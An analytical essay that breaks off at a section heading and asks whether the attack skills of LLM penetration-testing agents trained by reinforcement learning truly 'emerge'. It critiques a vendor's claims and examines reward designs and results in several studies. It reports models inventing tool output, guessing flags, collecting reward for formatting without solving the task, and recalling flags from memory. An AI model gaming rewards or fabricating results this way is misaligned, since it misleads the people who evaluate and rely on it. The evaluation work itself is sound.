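# Training language models in simulated attack environments: telling emergent tool use from scripted or memorised behaviour

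## The claim that hacking skill emerges, and what it could mean

Penetration testing is the practice of attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses before a criminal does. Since 2023, researchers and companies have built systems in which a language model does some or all of that work. Some of them also train the model in simulated attack environments, which are isolated practice systems with deliberately planted weaknesses. Some developers report that the model then acquires skills nobody built into it. Penligent's *Beyond OpenAI* (15 July 2025), a post introducing the company's automated penetration tester, makes this claim unusually plainly.

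Penligent reported that its system "detects and bypasses missing CAPTCHA logic" (a CAPTCHA is a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors). It said the system also used nmap, which maps the services on a network, and Metasploit, a collection of ready-made attacks, with "scenario-specific parameter tuning". The company had also observed the system adapting to cloud and container environments and capturing network traffic to extract credentials. "These aren't scripted behaviors—they emerge from our reinforcement learning workflows", the company wrote, and it gave equal credit to fine-tuning across "hundreds of expert-simulated attack environments".

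Some of the wording is unclear. Bypassing *missing* CAPTCHA logic most naturally means finding a page where the check is absent or the server does not enforce it. That is useful to a tester, but it is different from solving a CAPTCHA, and elsewhere in the post Penligent listed "captcha solving" among the problems it had overcome with hand-built components. "Parameter tuning" is also vague, since it could describe an agent that adjusts to a target's responses or one that always picks the same option for a web server. The term "expert-simulated" does not specify what the experts put into the environments. If a few dozen of the several hundred exercises contained an unenforced CAPTCHA, the resulting skill would not be very surprising.

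As support, Penligent described a demonstration against a fictional start-up, in which the system took under two minutes to do what takes a human tester over thirty. It also said that the system performs "at parity with expert teams" on public hacking exercises and custom targets, but gave no score. It reported that the system had exploited an authentication scheme in ways that Penligent's own senior testers "hadn't anticipated". This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it shows what the testers expected, and a language model has typically been trained on far more published accounts of attacks than any one tester has read. Penligent did not name the base model (the model before attack training) in the post, and it published no full record of an attempt.

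In its July 2025 post, Penligent promised a "comprehensive benchmark comparison report" against academic and commercial rivals, and said early results put its product ahead of every other system built on a language model. That report does not seem to have appeared. Three weeks later the company published Penligent's *The AI‑Powered Pentest Revolution* (2025), which compares products in a grid of ticks, crosses and warning signs, without measurements. Penligent's *Top AI Pentesting Tools in 2025* compares features in words. By October 2026 the company had become more careful. In a comparison with the open-source rival PentAGI, reviewed on 20 October, it wrote of both products that "No benchmark is established by this article". Four days later it reviewed a buyers' guide, Penligent's *AI Penetration Testing*, and said it had removed "unsupported rankings, performance estimates and a fictional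 timed exploitation scenario". That correction applied only to the guide, not to the July 2025 post. On the current product page, Penligent's *AI Pentesting for Security Teams*, the company labels the figures in the sample dashboard as "not live test results". The claim therefore has no more support now than when the company made it, about three weeks before the product's first public release according to Penligent's *Changelog* (2025).

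None of this shows that Penligent's claim is false, and others have made similar ones. He, Dong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 81 papers in *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* and concluded that training by reward enables agents "to discover previously undocumented attack strategies". In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, called "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model and reported an improvement on earlier models, especially on multi-step simulated attacks, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks, and the skill arose from training in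 coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour.

That is also a claim of emergence, but nearly the opposite of Penligent's. Anthropic's model reportedly became good at attacks without attack training, whereas Penligent credits the attack training. If general training alone can produce the skill, a vendor who starts from a capable general model has to show what training on simulated attacks added.

### Agents, exercises and training

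A language model on its own produces text. It becomes an agent when software repeatedly runs the commands or tool calls it writes and returns the results, which the model uses to choose its next step. In the first systems, as He and colleagues recount, a person typed in the model's commands and pasted the output back. Developers later gave the model direct access to scanners and a command line, then divided the work among several cooperating agents. Since 2025, some have trained the model itself by reward.

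The scaffold is the software and prompts around the model, including its starting instructions, the memory it can consult, any planner that hands it subtasks, and any rules about which tool to run when. A customer sees only the combined behaviour of model and scaffold. If the system runs a scan, gets a strange reply and changes its approach, the change may have come from the model or from code an engineer wrote for exactly that reply.

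Much of the training and testing uses capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, security exercises in which the solver exploits a weakness to recover a hidden string, the flag. A program can check the flag, so developers can easily score thousands of attempts. But scoring is mostly all or nothing, and He and colleagues point out that an agent which completes every step except the final submission gets zero, the same as one that never made a serious attempt. The target is also known in advance, isolated from other machines and undefended, and it always contains a weakness, so anyone who learns only from these exercises learns to expect one.

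Developers train models on this material in two main ways. The first is fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on narrower material. Here that material is usually demonstrations, which are records of an expert's steps that the model learns to reproduce. CTF competitors often publish write-ups of their solutions, so demonstrations are plentiful and cheap. The second is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts the exercise many times and training makes the actions in rewarded attempts more likely. In a CTF challenge, the model can be rewarded simply for finding the flag. Because this reward doesn't depend on how the model finds the flag, people look to RL for strategies that no expert showed the model. But failed attempts earn nothing, and He and colleagues note that successful attack sequences are rare and that agents need a great many attempts to learn from them.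 This raises the question of whether RL creates a skill or strengthens one that the model already showed occasionally.

Developers also mix the two methods, and descriptions of their work can blur the distinction. The survey by He and colleagues lists one project as online RL in a table but describes it in the text as a model fine-tuned on published write-ups. A reader who relied on the table would attribute skills to reinforcement learning that, according to the text, came from imitation.

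Agents act partly at random, so the same agent can solve a challenge once and fail it the next time. The measure pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k independent attempts. An agent that solves a certain challenge in one try out of fifty will almost certainly fail on a single attempt. Over a hundred attempts, its chance of at least one success is about 87 per cent, although nothing about the agent has changed. He and colleagues describe an experiment that put each agent through an identical scenario 100 times and found success rates between 25 and 85 per cent, depending on the model. A company that films one successful run has therefore shown little more than that the agent's success rate is above zero.

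### What "emerge" might assert

A developer who says that a skill emerged may mean that it was unscripted, untaught, or new to the model, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

A behaviour is unscripted if the model chooses it without any rule in the scaffold or line in the prompt calling for it. Read literally, Penligent's sentence means only this, which is a weak claim because a model that had memorised an expert's solution command for command would qualify.

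A behaviour is untaught if nobody demonstrated it and nobody directly rewarded it, but both conditions can be hard to apply. A developer may have kept a technique out of the fine-tuning set that the base model had already seen in fifty write-ups during its original training on web text. Developers should therefore state which training data the claim covers, but they rarely do. The word "directly" is also ambiguous, because rewarding the agent for reaching the flag in a sense rewards every step on the way to it. If the designer of an exercise put the flag behind an unenforced CAPTCHA and left no other way in, rewarding the flag effectively rewards the bypass. The behaviour could fairly be called untaught if there were several ways in and the agent settled on one that the designer never foresaw.

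A behaviour is new to the model if the base model could not produce it at any tested budget, meaning the number of attempts and amount of computation the tester allowed. The definition is limited to tested budgets because no finite test can show that a model would never succeed. A model with a success rate of one in three hundred could easily fail a hundred times in a row.

These claims can't be ranked from weak to strong. A skill can be new to the model because demonstrations taught it, and a skill that no demonstration taught may already have been in the base model. Penligent writes that its behaviours "emerge from" training, which implies that the training made some difference. Many readers will also infer that the demonstrations left these behaviours out and that the base model lacked them, but the phrase implies neither.

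### Earlier uses of the word

They will do so partly because of how AI research has used the word "emergent". In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a space with movable boxes and ramps. The training objective was the game itself. During training the agents went through six phases of strategy, each of which put pressure on the opposing team to adapt. For example, after the hiders learned to build shelters out of several boxes, the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls.

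In the hide-and-seek experiment by Baker and colleagues, nobody scripted or demonstrated the use of ramps, or rewarded it specifically. The agents were not language models and had read nothing, so their tool use was new to them as well as unscripted and untaught. A language model that has read the manual for nmap, by contrast, starts with information about the tool. Baker and colleagues also proposed transfer tests to measure particular abilities, and used them to compare the hide-and-seek agents with agents trained by another method and with randomly initialised ones. A vendor that calls its model's hacking skill "emergent" could make the same kind of comparison.

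Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined the term differently in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent when larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. They were interested in prediction, since extrapolating from small models that perform at chance will not reveal what a larger one can do. Their definition compares models of different sizes regardless of what they were trained on, so a skill could count as emergent even if every training example demonstrated it.

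In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo objected that the choice of metric may create the sudden jump. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the argument, scores on all-or-nothing measures such as exact match rise sharply at a certain model size, while the probabilities that a model assigns to the right words improve smoothly. Suppose an attack has ten steps, each of which succeeds independently with the same probability. Raising the success rate per step from 80 to 95 per cent raises the success rate of the whole attack from about 11 to about 60 per cent. Counting only captured flags can therefore make steady improvement in the steps look like the sudden arrival of an ability. Schaeffer and colleagues were not writing about attack agents, but CTF scoring is also an all-or-nothing measure.

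There are serious replies to this objection. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that a smooth metric can also mislead. The Brier score, one of the metrics in dispute, measures the error in probabilistic guesses, so lower is better. On questions with four options and evenly spread answers, a model that always puts all its confidence in the first option scores 1.5, and a model that spreads its confidence equally scores 0.75. The second looks twice as good, though neither has learned anything about the questions. The same paper ties emergence to pre-training loss, roughly the model's average error in predicting text. It concludes, in a passage that *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes, that abilities appear when the loss reaches "a certain tipping point" and that continuous metrics do not remove it. *Emergent Abilities in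 Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also rejects the idea that the jumps are all illusory, citing modular arithmetic and some translation tasks where they remain after a change of metric.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* also reports the view of Lu and colleagues that supposedly emergent abilities come from a mix of memory, linguistic knowledge and in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt). This objection may be more useful for judging an attack agent than the dispute about smoothness, because it concerns what the model already had.

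*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) uses an even stricter sense of emergence, taken from complexity science. In this sense, a system of many parts shows emergence when it has new higher-level properties that can be described with a few variables instead of all the detailed mechanisms. Penligent offered no evidence of emergence in this sense, and readers don't need such evidence to decide whether to believe its post.

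### Where a behaviour can come from

It is more practical to take one behaviour at a time and ask which of at least five possible origins it has. Suppose an agent changes how its scanning tool behaves when a target responds slowly.

An engineer may have written the change into the scaffold as a rule that fires when replies take too long. In that case, the model doesn't have to contribute anything, and the behaviour would probably stay if the vendor switched to another model.

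Alternatively, people may have taught the model to make this adjustment, either by fine-tuning it on records of experts doing so or by rewarding it for the adjustment during training. The model would then have a real and quite possibly valuable skill, but one it was deliberately trained to have.

Recalled behaviour looks similar to taught behaviour from outside, but the model is reproducing a solution it has seen to this target or a near copy. A taught agent has learned to adjust to slow targets, while a recalling agent has learned the particular setting that once worked on this one. The recalling agent may choose that setting before it has seen any sign of slowness, which is a useful clue to look for in a trajectory (the full record of an attempt, with the model's messages, its tool calls and their results). A comparison of a fixed benchmark with live competitions, cited by He and colleagues,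 found 71 cases in which agents retrieved flags from memory.

The base model may also have had the skill already, with training only making it more reliable. For example, it might have adjusted its scanner in one attempt out of thirty before RL and in four out of five afterwards. That would be a large gain for customers, who would no longer have to run the tool many times to get a result. It would still not support the vendor's account for someone assessing risk, because anyone with the base model and enough patience already had the capability.

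Finally, the training may have led the model to combine simpler skills in a way that was new to it. In this case, the base model could already read a tool's documentation, tell a slow target from a fast one, and change a setting when asked, but it never combined these skills on its own, and no demonstration showed it how. The word "emergent" fits this origin best, because the behaviour is unscripted, untaught and new to the model. This origin is also the hardest to establish. No direct sign identifies a combination as new, so researchers mostly have to rule out the other explanations.

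A single attack can have several of these origins. The scaffold might script the first scan, the model might then use a well-known weakness it has memorised, and a habit learned from demonstrations might get it past the login page. A claim about what "the system" learned is therefore too coarse to test, and a vendor should be willing to name the behaviour it means. One test will seldom be enough to identify that behaviour's origin. If the trained model succeeds where the base model failed, the result is equally consistent with a demonstrated skill, a solution memorised from the fine-tuning set and a new combination.

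| Origin of the behaviour | What one should then see | What would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Written into the scaffold | The behaviour vanishes when the tester strips the scaffold down, and persists when another competent model takes the trained model's place. | The trained model shows the behaviour in a bare agent loop, with no rule or prompt that calls for it. |
| Demonstrated or directly rewarded | The behaviour occurs in the demonstrations, or the reward gives credit for it. Removing that material and retraining weakens it. | A model retrained without those demonstrations and rewards still shows the behaviour. |
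| Recalled | The agent does well on published targets and badly on altered or recent ones. It may choose the right action before it has inspected the target. | The agent does equally well on targets built after its training ended, and on altered targets where the known solution fails. |
| Already present, now more reliable | The base model, in the same scaffold, succeeds now and then over many attempts. Training raises pass@1 far more than pass@k at large k. | The base model fails at every tested budget while the trained model succeeds. This holds only up to the largest budget tested. |
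| Newly combined from simpler skills | The base model manages each simpler skill separately but not the whole. The trained model manages the whole on held-out targets, which played no part in its training. | The whole sequence turns up in the training material, the base model produces it given enough attempts, or the trained model fails on held-out targets that require it. |

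## What the demonstrations and rewards teach directly

Deliberate teaching is the only origin of a behaviour that an outsider can often check without running the model. If a developer publishes the demonstrations, the reward and the prompt, a reader can pick one behaviour and check what the demonstrations showed, what earned reward, and what the developer left to trial and error.

The auditor checks whether the demonstrations contain the behaviour and in what form. A demonstration may record only an expert's commands, or also the reasoning behind them, which someone may have added afterwards. To check the reward, the auditor can compare two hypothetical attempts that both reach the flag, or both fail to, where only one shows the behaviour. If that attempt receives a higher reward, the developer rewarded the behaviour directly. If the rewards are equal, training can strengthen the behaviour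 only as far as it helps the model reach the flag.

The audit should also cover the prompt and the tool interface, because a model that follows a written instruction to call a tool has not discovered that behaviour itself. The behaviour that remains after excluding what the demonstrations, rewards, prompt and interface directly teach came from trial and error. Only that behaviour is untaught, at least by this training run.

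Readers can't run this audit on Penligent's post because it doesn't give the reward or the contents of the demonstrations. Several academic groups have published enough detail to try it on their work.

### Learning from demonstrations

Fine-tuning on demonstrations, usually called supervised fine-tuning, treats each record as text to predict. At every position the model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training raises the probability of the token in the expert's record. The quantity to minimise is

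L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the task together with whatever the tools have returned so far, yₜ is the token at position t of the demonstration, and p is the model's probability for it. If the model gave the expert's next token a probability of 0.05, that token adds about 3.0 to the loss. At 0.5 it adds about 0.7.

This loss does not depend on whether a command works. It penalises a different command that would have worked equally well, and treats the expert's pointless habits as correct. Write-ups also tend to leave out dead ends, so a model trained on them gets little practice in recovering from its own mistakes. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) gave this as a reason for adding reinforcement learning after imitation, since a model that has only copied a teacher is poorly prepared for situations the teacher never encountered.

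### Learning from a group of attempts

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The attack-training experiments below all use GRPO or a close variant. The model attempts the same task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training compares each score with the group's average. An older method, PPO, needed a separate estimate of the expected score for this comparison.

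For a group of N attempts with rewards r₁ to r_N, the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

where m is the mean of the group's rewards and s their standard deviation. Training makes what the model wrote in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the full objective for agents, where each attempt is a whole trajectory:

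J = (1/N) Σᵢ min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β·KL

Here ρᵢ is the probability of the attempt under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that produced it. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio outside a narrow band around 1, which limits how much one lucky attempt can change the model at once. KL measures how far the model has drifted from a reference model, usually the one training started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting.

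Suppose a model attempts one CTF challenge eight times and earns a reward of 1 for finding the flag and 0 otherwise. If one attempt succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success has an advantage of +2.65 and each failure has −0.38. If four succeed, each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure has −1. If seven succeed, each success has an advantage of +0.38 and the one failure has −2.65.

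If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and there is nothing to learn from. (*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the general result that the standard deviation is zero whenever all the pass-or-fail rewards are the same.) This matters for claims of emergence because GRPO can't reinforce a strategy the model never tries and has few chances to reinforce one it rarely tries. If a model succeeds once in 300 attempts, less than 3 per cent of its groups of eight will contain a success. The model can still reach new strategies gradually, since each update changes what it tries next.

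Dividing by the standard deviation also gives larger advantages to tasks that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves than to tasks it solves about half the time. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias. The usual fix, according to the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026), is to drop the division and use the raw difference from the mean. The guide also describes a second bias. The original formula averages over an attempt's length, so a long failure gets a weaker penalty per token than a short one.

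Training also reinforces useless steps, because the usual method for agents gives the same advantage to every token the model wrote in an attempt. If the one successful attempt began with a pointless scan, training reinforces the scan along with the step that found the flag. A habit that appears after reinforcement learning may therefore not have helped the model succeed.

### Pentest-R1: a reward for copying the expert

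In *Pentest-R1*, Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model in two stages and called both reinforcement learning. For the first stage, they collected more than 500 public walkthroughs of practice machines from sites such as Hack The Box and VulnHub, and extracted the commands and their output. Another language model then wrote a plausible thought before each command. After manual proofreading, they had about 14,000 steps. At each step, the model being trained saw the history and produced four candidates for the next thought and command, which a program compared with the expert's.

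A candidate earned up to 0.6 for its layout, 0.2 for the right step number and 1.0 for reproducing the expert's command exactly. A near copy earned part of that 1.0, for example 0.7 times its overlap with the expert's command, if the overlap was more than half. Suppose all four candidates have the right layout and step number. One copies the command exactly, one overlaps with it by 0.8, and two contain different commands. Their rewards are 1.8, 1.36, 0.8 and 0.8, and their advantages are about +1.45, +0.40, −0.93 and −0.93. Because nobody ran the commands, training makes the last two less likely even if they would have worked.

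The first stage is therefore a scored form of imitation. Unlike in supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from its own candidates and gets credit for near misses. But the target is still the expert's command, so a new strategy could not have earned the accuracy reward at this stage.

In the second stage, the model acted in InterCode-CTF, a live environment of CTF challenges, with eight turns per attempt. It earned 1.0 for capturing the flag and 0.1 for each valid command that ran successfully. It lost 0.1 for each malformed or failed command and 0.2 for ending on a wrong flag. The model was now free to find its own route, but the reward still directly taught it to issue commands that run, since eight harmless ones earn 0.8 without a flag. Read literally, the scheme also favours slow solutions, because a flag on the second turn, after one clean command, earns 1.1, while a flag on the eighth,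 after seven clean commands, earns 1.7.

Kong and colleagues then tested each ingredient separately on two benchmarks, AutoPenBench (33 penetration-testing tasks) and Cybench (40 tasks from professional CTF competitions). A task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

| Training | AutoPenBench, of 33 | Cybench, of 40 |
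|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1 (3.0%) | 3 (7.5%) |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the walkthroughs | 1 (3.0%) | 3 (7.5%) |
| First stage only (reward for matching the expert) | 3 (9.1%) | 5 (12.5%) |
| Second stage only (live challenges) | 3 (9.1%) | 4 (10.0%) |
| Both stages | 8 (24.2%) | 6 (15.0%) |

The paper concludes that the two stages are both critical and work in synergy, but the task counts give this only limited support. Fisher's exact test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide as the one observed. On AutoPenBench, it gives about 0.03 for the full recipe's eight tasks against the base model's one, which is fair evidence that the whole recipe helped. It gives about 0.19 for eight tasks against three with a single stage, which is weak evidence that two stages beat one. For three against one it gives about 0.6, so the data don't show that either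 stage alone beats no training. The table doesn't report the spread across repeated training runs, which would add to the uncertainty. On Cybench, the full recipe solved three more tasks than the base model and one more than the first stage alone. The ranking against commercial models is just as uncertain, since the trained model came second on AutoPenBench with eight tasks, against nine for Gemini 2.5 Flash and seven for GPT-4o.

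The subtask results make the effect of training harder to interpret. The base model completed 29.7 per cent of AutoPenBench subtasks, compared with 33.8 per cent after the first stage and 33.4 per cent after both. The fully trained model therefore finished more tasks than the first-stage model without completing more of the listed steps. It may have been better at finishing what it started, or it may have found routes that the list of subtasks doesn't cover, which Kong and colleagues mention as a general possibility. The second explanation would matter much more to a claim of emergence, but choosing between them would require examining the trajectories.

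The experiment also lacks a comparison with ordinary supervised fine-tuning followed by the live stage, so we can't tell whether the first stage needed a reward. According to the abstract, the live stage develops "robust error self-correction", but the results, which cover completions and token use, don't include how often the model recovered from an error.

### Random-Crypto, component by component

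Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) used no demonstrations in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*. They wrote a generator, Random-Crypto, that produces CTF challenges from 50 types of flawed or simple encryption, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the easy ones for about 250 steps. The model made eight attempts at each challenge and could run Python code up to four times per attempt. Unusually, they published a separate curve for each part of the reward.

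| Component | Reward | At the start | At the end | Timing of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid tool call | 0.2 | about 95% | about 95% | none |
| Code runs without error | 0.5 | 39% | 56% | mostly the first 30 steps |
| Answer in the required format | 0.1 | about 40% | nearly 80% | the first 50 steps |
| Correct flag | 1.0 | 10% | 30% | gradual, over the whole run |

Muzsai and colleagues explain that tool calls stayed flat because the prompt dictated them. It specified the exact form of a call and instructed the model never to guess a flag before seeing a tool's output. At first the model often broke the rule against guessing by writing working code and then inventing the output, so the researchers added penalties for made-up output and for flags offered before any work. The trained agent was therefore following a written instruction, reinforced by a penalty, when it ran its code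 and waited for the result, though an observer might call this a learned habit of checking.

An attempt could earn 0.8 out of a possible 1.8 without solving anything, by calling the tool correctly, running any code that didn't crash and giving a wrong answer in the right format. Multiplying each reward by its success rate and adding the results gives an average of about 0.53 at the start and 0.85 at the end, close to the reported rise from 0.6 to 0.9. Solved challenges account for roughly three-fifths of that increase. Even at the end, well over half of the average reward came from the other components, so a rising reward curve alone would have been weak evidence of codebreaking ability.

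A reward component's effect depends on more than its size, because GRPO cancels out whatever every attempt in a group receives. The 0.2 for tool calls had almost no effect on training, since nearly all attempts earned it, but whether the code ran cleanly varied a lot. If all eight attempts at a hard challenge use the right formats but fail, four with code that runs and four with code that crashes, they earn 0.8 and 0.3 respectively. Their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if four of them had found the flag. This probably explains why, when Muzsai and colleagues first included harder challenges, the model kept earning the formatting and syntax rewards but stopped pursuing solutions. They responded by restricting training to easy challenges.

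The threefold rise in solved challenges is the gain that can be attributed to trial and error, because nobody demonstrated solutions and the rise was slow, unlike the quick gains in formatting. The rise alone doesn't show whether the model became better at breaking ciphers or stopped throwing away correct code by answering too early. According to the abstract, ablation studies trace the gains to "enhanced tool usage and procedural reasoning", but the three training runs in the paper differ only in whether and when the model got hints. None of them removes a component of the reward.

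The headline result is also uncertain. In the text, pass@8 on unseen challenges rises from 0.35 to 0.88, but in the tables the base model with tools and no hints scores 0.10, and the same trained model's gain is 0.78. The 0.10 comes from the full set of 50 test challenges, while the paper describes the trained scores as results on the easy subset. If that's right, the table compares a score on easy challenges with one on challenges of mixed difficulty. The 0.35 can't be a score on 50 challenges, because it would require solving 17.5 of them. It may be the base model's score on the easy subset, in which case the gain would be 0.53, which is still large. The trained model was still inconsistent, solving only 24 per cent of the challenges in at least five of eight attempts.

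Transfer to other material was weak. On picoCTF, a set of 120 challenges from a student competition, the models trained with hints for some or all of the run reached a pass@8 of 0.18. The baseline is again in doubt, because it is 0.10 in the text but 0.07 when calculated by subtraction from the table. The model trained without hints, which produced the headline result of 0.88, gained only 0.01, or about one challenge. However, 95 of the 120 challenges came with files that the agent could not process efficiently.

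A second test used 135 multiple-choice questions on cryptography. One of the three trained models improved from 0.04 to 0.19, which Muzsai and colleagues took as evidence of transferable problem-solving. The low scores make that doubtful. Eight random guesses at a question with eight options and one right answer would include the right answer about 66 per cent of the time. A model scoring 0.04 must mostly be failing to give an acceptable answer, so it may have improved more at answering in the expected form than at cryptography.

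### Imitation against reinforcement learning

Kong and colleagues found that plain imitation added nothing. In *Pen-Strategist*, Ginige, Marasinghe and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to propose the next strategy in a penetration test, using about 2,200 examples from write-ups of 240 practice machines. Here too, imitation through supervised fine-tuning improved the proposals only marginally, whereas GRPO raised their similarity to the reference strategies from 0.39 to 0.73.

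That comparison favours GRPO by construction, because the test applied the same criteria as the main part of GRPO's reward, a GPT-4o score for how similar each proposal was to the reference strategy. As in the first stage of Pentest-R1, the reward was based on resemblance to a known answer, and nobody tried the strategy on a machine. There is some evidence of practical benefit. Ginige and colleagues put the models inside an existing scaffold and ran 20 picoCTF challenges five times each. The base model succeeded in 5 of 100 runs, and the GRPO-trained model in 17. They did not run the imitation-only model in this test, so it can't compare the two training methods.

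Normann and colleagues got nearly the opposite result in a larger and more careful experiment. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on Linux privilege escalation, the step in which an attacker who already has an ordinary account gains full control of the machine. The model first learned to imitate 2,000 successful trajectories that a stronger model had produced in freshly generated environments, and then trained with reinforcement learning. The test had 12 scenarios with ten runs each, and the researchers kept its specific programs, passwords and file paths out of training. The base model succeeded within 20 rounds in 49 of the 120 runs. Imitation raised that by 46, to 95, and reinforcement learning raised it by another 17, to 112.

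Imitation and reinforcement learning improved different things. After imitation, the model still failed about half of its runs on two kinds of weakness that it had seen in training, because it tried too few candidates or ran out of rounds midway. Reinforcement learning raised the score on both to ten out of ten. The score on the one family of weaknesses that the researchers had withheld from all training went from zero to two out of ten, and those eight failures were the final model's only ones. Normann and colleagues suggested that the base model knew too little about that technology, and that reinforcement learning tends to amplify what a model has already learned in pretraining.

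The demonstrations are a likely reason why imitation worked here and failed in Pentest-R1. Normann and colleagues recorded theirs with the same tools that the trained model would use, and before fine-tuning they replaced the teacher's prompt with the one the trained model would get. For Pentest-R1, Kong and colleagues took theirs from articles that people wrote for human readers, and a model that was given each command then wrote a thought to justify it. Normann and colleagues tested something close to this by letting the teacher see the solution while it worked. With the full reasoning kept, students of this informed teacher succeeded in 65.2 per cent of 500 runs, against 73.2 per cent for students of a teacher that had not seen the solution. When the reasoning was removed, the success rate for the uninformed teacher's students was 56.4 per cent. Auditors should therefore check how the developer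 made the demonstrations, as well as which techniques they contain.

Work outside attack training also finds that imitation can produce most of the improvement. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested both methods on diagnosing failed training runs of AI models. In a pilot, 1,200 demonstrations brought the score on the hard tasks to 0.785, while 15 steps of GRPO from the base model moved it from 0.311 to 0.314. Fifteen steps is very few, but reinforcement learning also added only modest gains on top of imitation in the full study. The formula explains why. After imitation, the model's remaining errors were mostly identical from one attempt to the next, so GRPO had little variation within a group to learn from.

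*Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which models were trained to find vulnerabilities by querying a map of a program's code. A model that began with imitation went on to use about 17 turns per attempt. When training started directly with GRPO, the model never made a tool call, so there were no successful queries to reinforce.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always need a demonstration first. Bradway, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2026), in *unix-ctf*, chose a base model that already produced well-formed tool calls and trained it to find flags hidden using obscure Unix features. They put eight flags in each environment because, with only one, most groups of attempts would have consisted entirely of failures. On 15 techniques held out of the GRPO training, the base model solved 26 of 225 tasks, and after GRPO alone it solved 62. When GRPO followed a short round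 of imitation on 492 successful solutions by another model, it solved 98.

The researchers treat that imitation round as teaching format rather than skill. But the 492 records are complete solutions, so they also demonstrate problem-solving, and an auditor should check whether any of them use the held-out techniques. There is also no result for imitation alone. GRPO after imitation earned by far the higher training reward, but on an outside benchmark of 100 CTF challenges it solved 23, the same as the base model, while GRPO alone solved 32. That gap could well be chance, particularly as Bradway and colleagues trained each version only once. Still, the higher-reward version's lack of improvement over the base model is a good reason not to accept a reward curve as proof of general skill.

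### Small bonuses can teach whole habits

Most of these rewards include a minor term for efficiency or tidiness. Normann and colleagues measured the effect of such terms by comparing a reward for success alone with versions that added a bonus for using few rounds, a small bonus for low running time, or both. At their best checkpoints, the models trained with these four rewards reached 87 to 90 per cent success on freshly generated test environments, up from 76 per cent after imitation, so rewarding success alone was enough to get nearly all of the benefit.

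The results diverged with longer training. After 1,000 steps, models rewarded for success alone scored 83 per cent, and those also given the rounds bonus scored 75. Each figure comes from 100 runs, so one eight-point gap could be noise, but adding the rounds bonus to the running-time version also lowered the score by eight points. In the trajectories, models trained with the rounds bonus often tried familiar attacks in their first round, before seeing any evidence that the target was vulnerable to them, which may explain the lower scores.

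An agent that chooses its action before inspecting the target appears to be recalling a solution, but here a speed bonus produced the same behaviour on targets the model had never seen, so that behaviour alone does not show memorisation. The audit can reveal the bonus's effect where observation alone might not. If two successful attempts differed only in whether the agent inspected the target first, the one without the inspection would receive the higher reward, so the developers had directly rewarded skipping it.

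The same questions give the following results for the other training runs.

| Training run | Demonstrated | Rewarded apart from reaching the goal | Left to trial and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues, Pentest-R1 | Commands from walkthroughs, with thoughts that a model added later | Layout and copying the expert, then commands that run | The route to the flag, in the second stage only |
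| Muzsai and colleagues, Random-Crypto | Nothing | Tool-call format, code that runs, answer format | How to break each cipher |
| Ginige and colleagues, Pen-Strategist | Reference strategies, as the target of the reward | Resemblance to the reference, layout, length, use of English | The model's own reasoning towards the reference strategy |
| Bradway and colleagues, GRPO alone | Nothing | Few turns, few wrong flags | Where to look and which Unix tool to use |
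| Bradway and colleagues, imitation first | 492 successful solutions | Few turns, few wrong flags | The same, less whatever the solutions showed |

These results seem too weak to support He and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning lets agents discover undocumented attack strategies. He and colleagues cite Pentest-R1 as an example of the new approach, but its first stage rewards copying and its evidence consists of task counts. To support a claim of discovery, researchers would have to identify a strategy in the trained model's trajectories and show that it is missing from the demonstrations, which none of the experiments above does.

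The two runs without demonstrations best support a weaker claim, that some of the improvement was untaught. In both Random-Crypto and the GRPO-only version of unix-ctf, models learned to solve more challenges when nobody had shown them how. What they learned may not have been new to them, since any large language model has read about simple ciphers and Unix tools. A vendor that uses both demonstrations and rewards, as Penligent says it does, could publish results for the base model, each method alone and the two together, with enough tasks to distinguish the results.

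## Separating the model's skill from the software around it

An audit of the demonstrations and rewards shows what went into the model but not what the scaffold contributes. The prompt in Random-Crypto made a small contribution of this kind by specifying the form of every tool call, and commercial scaffolds contribute far more.

### How a scaffold passes for skill

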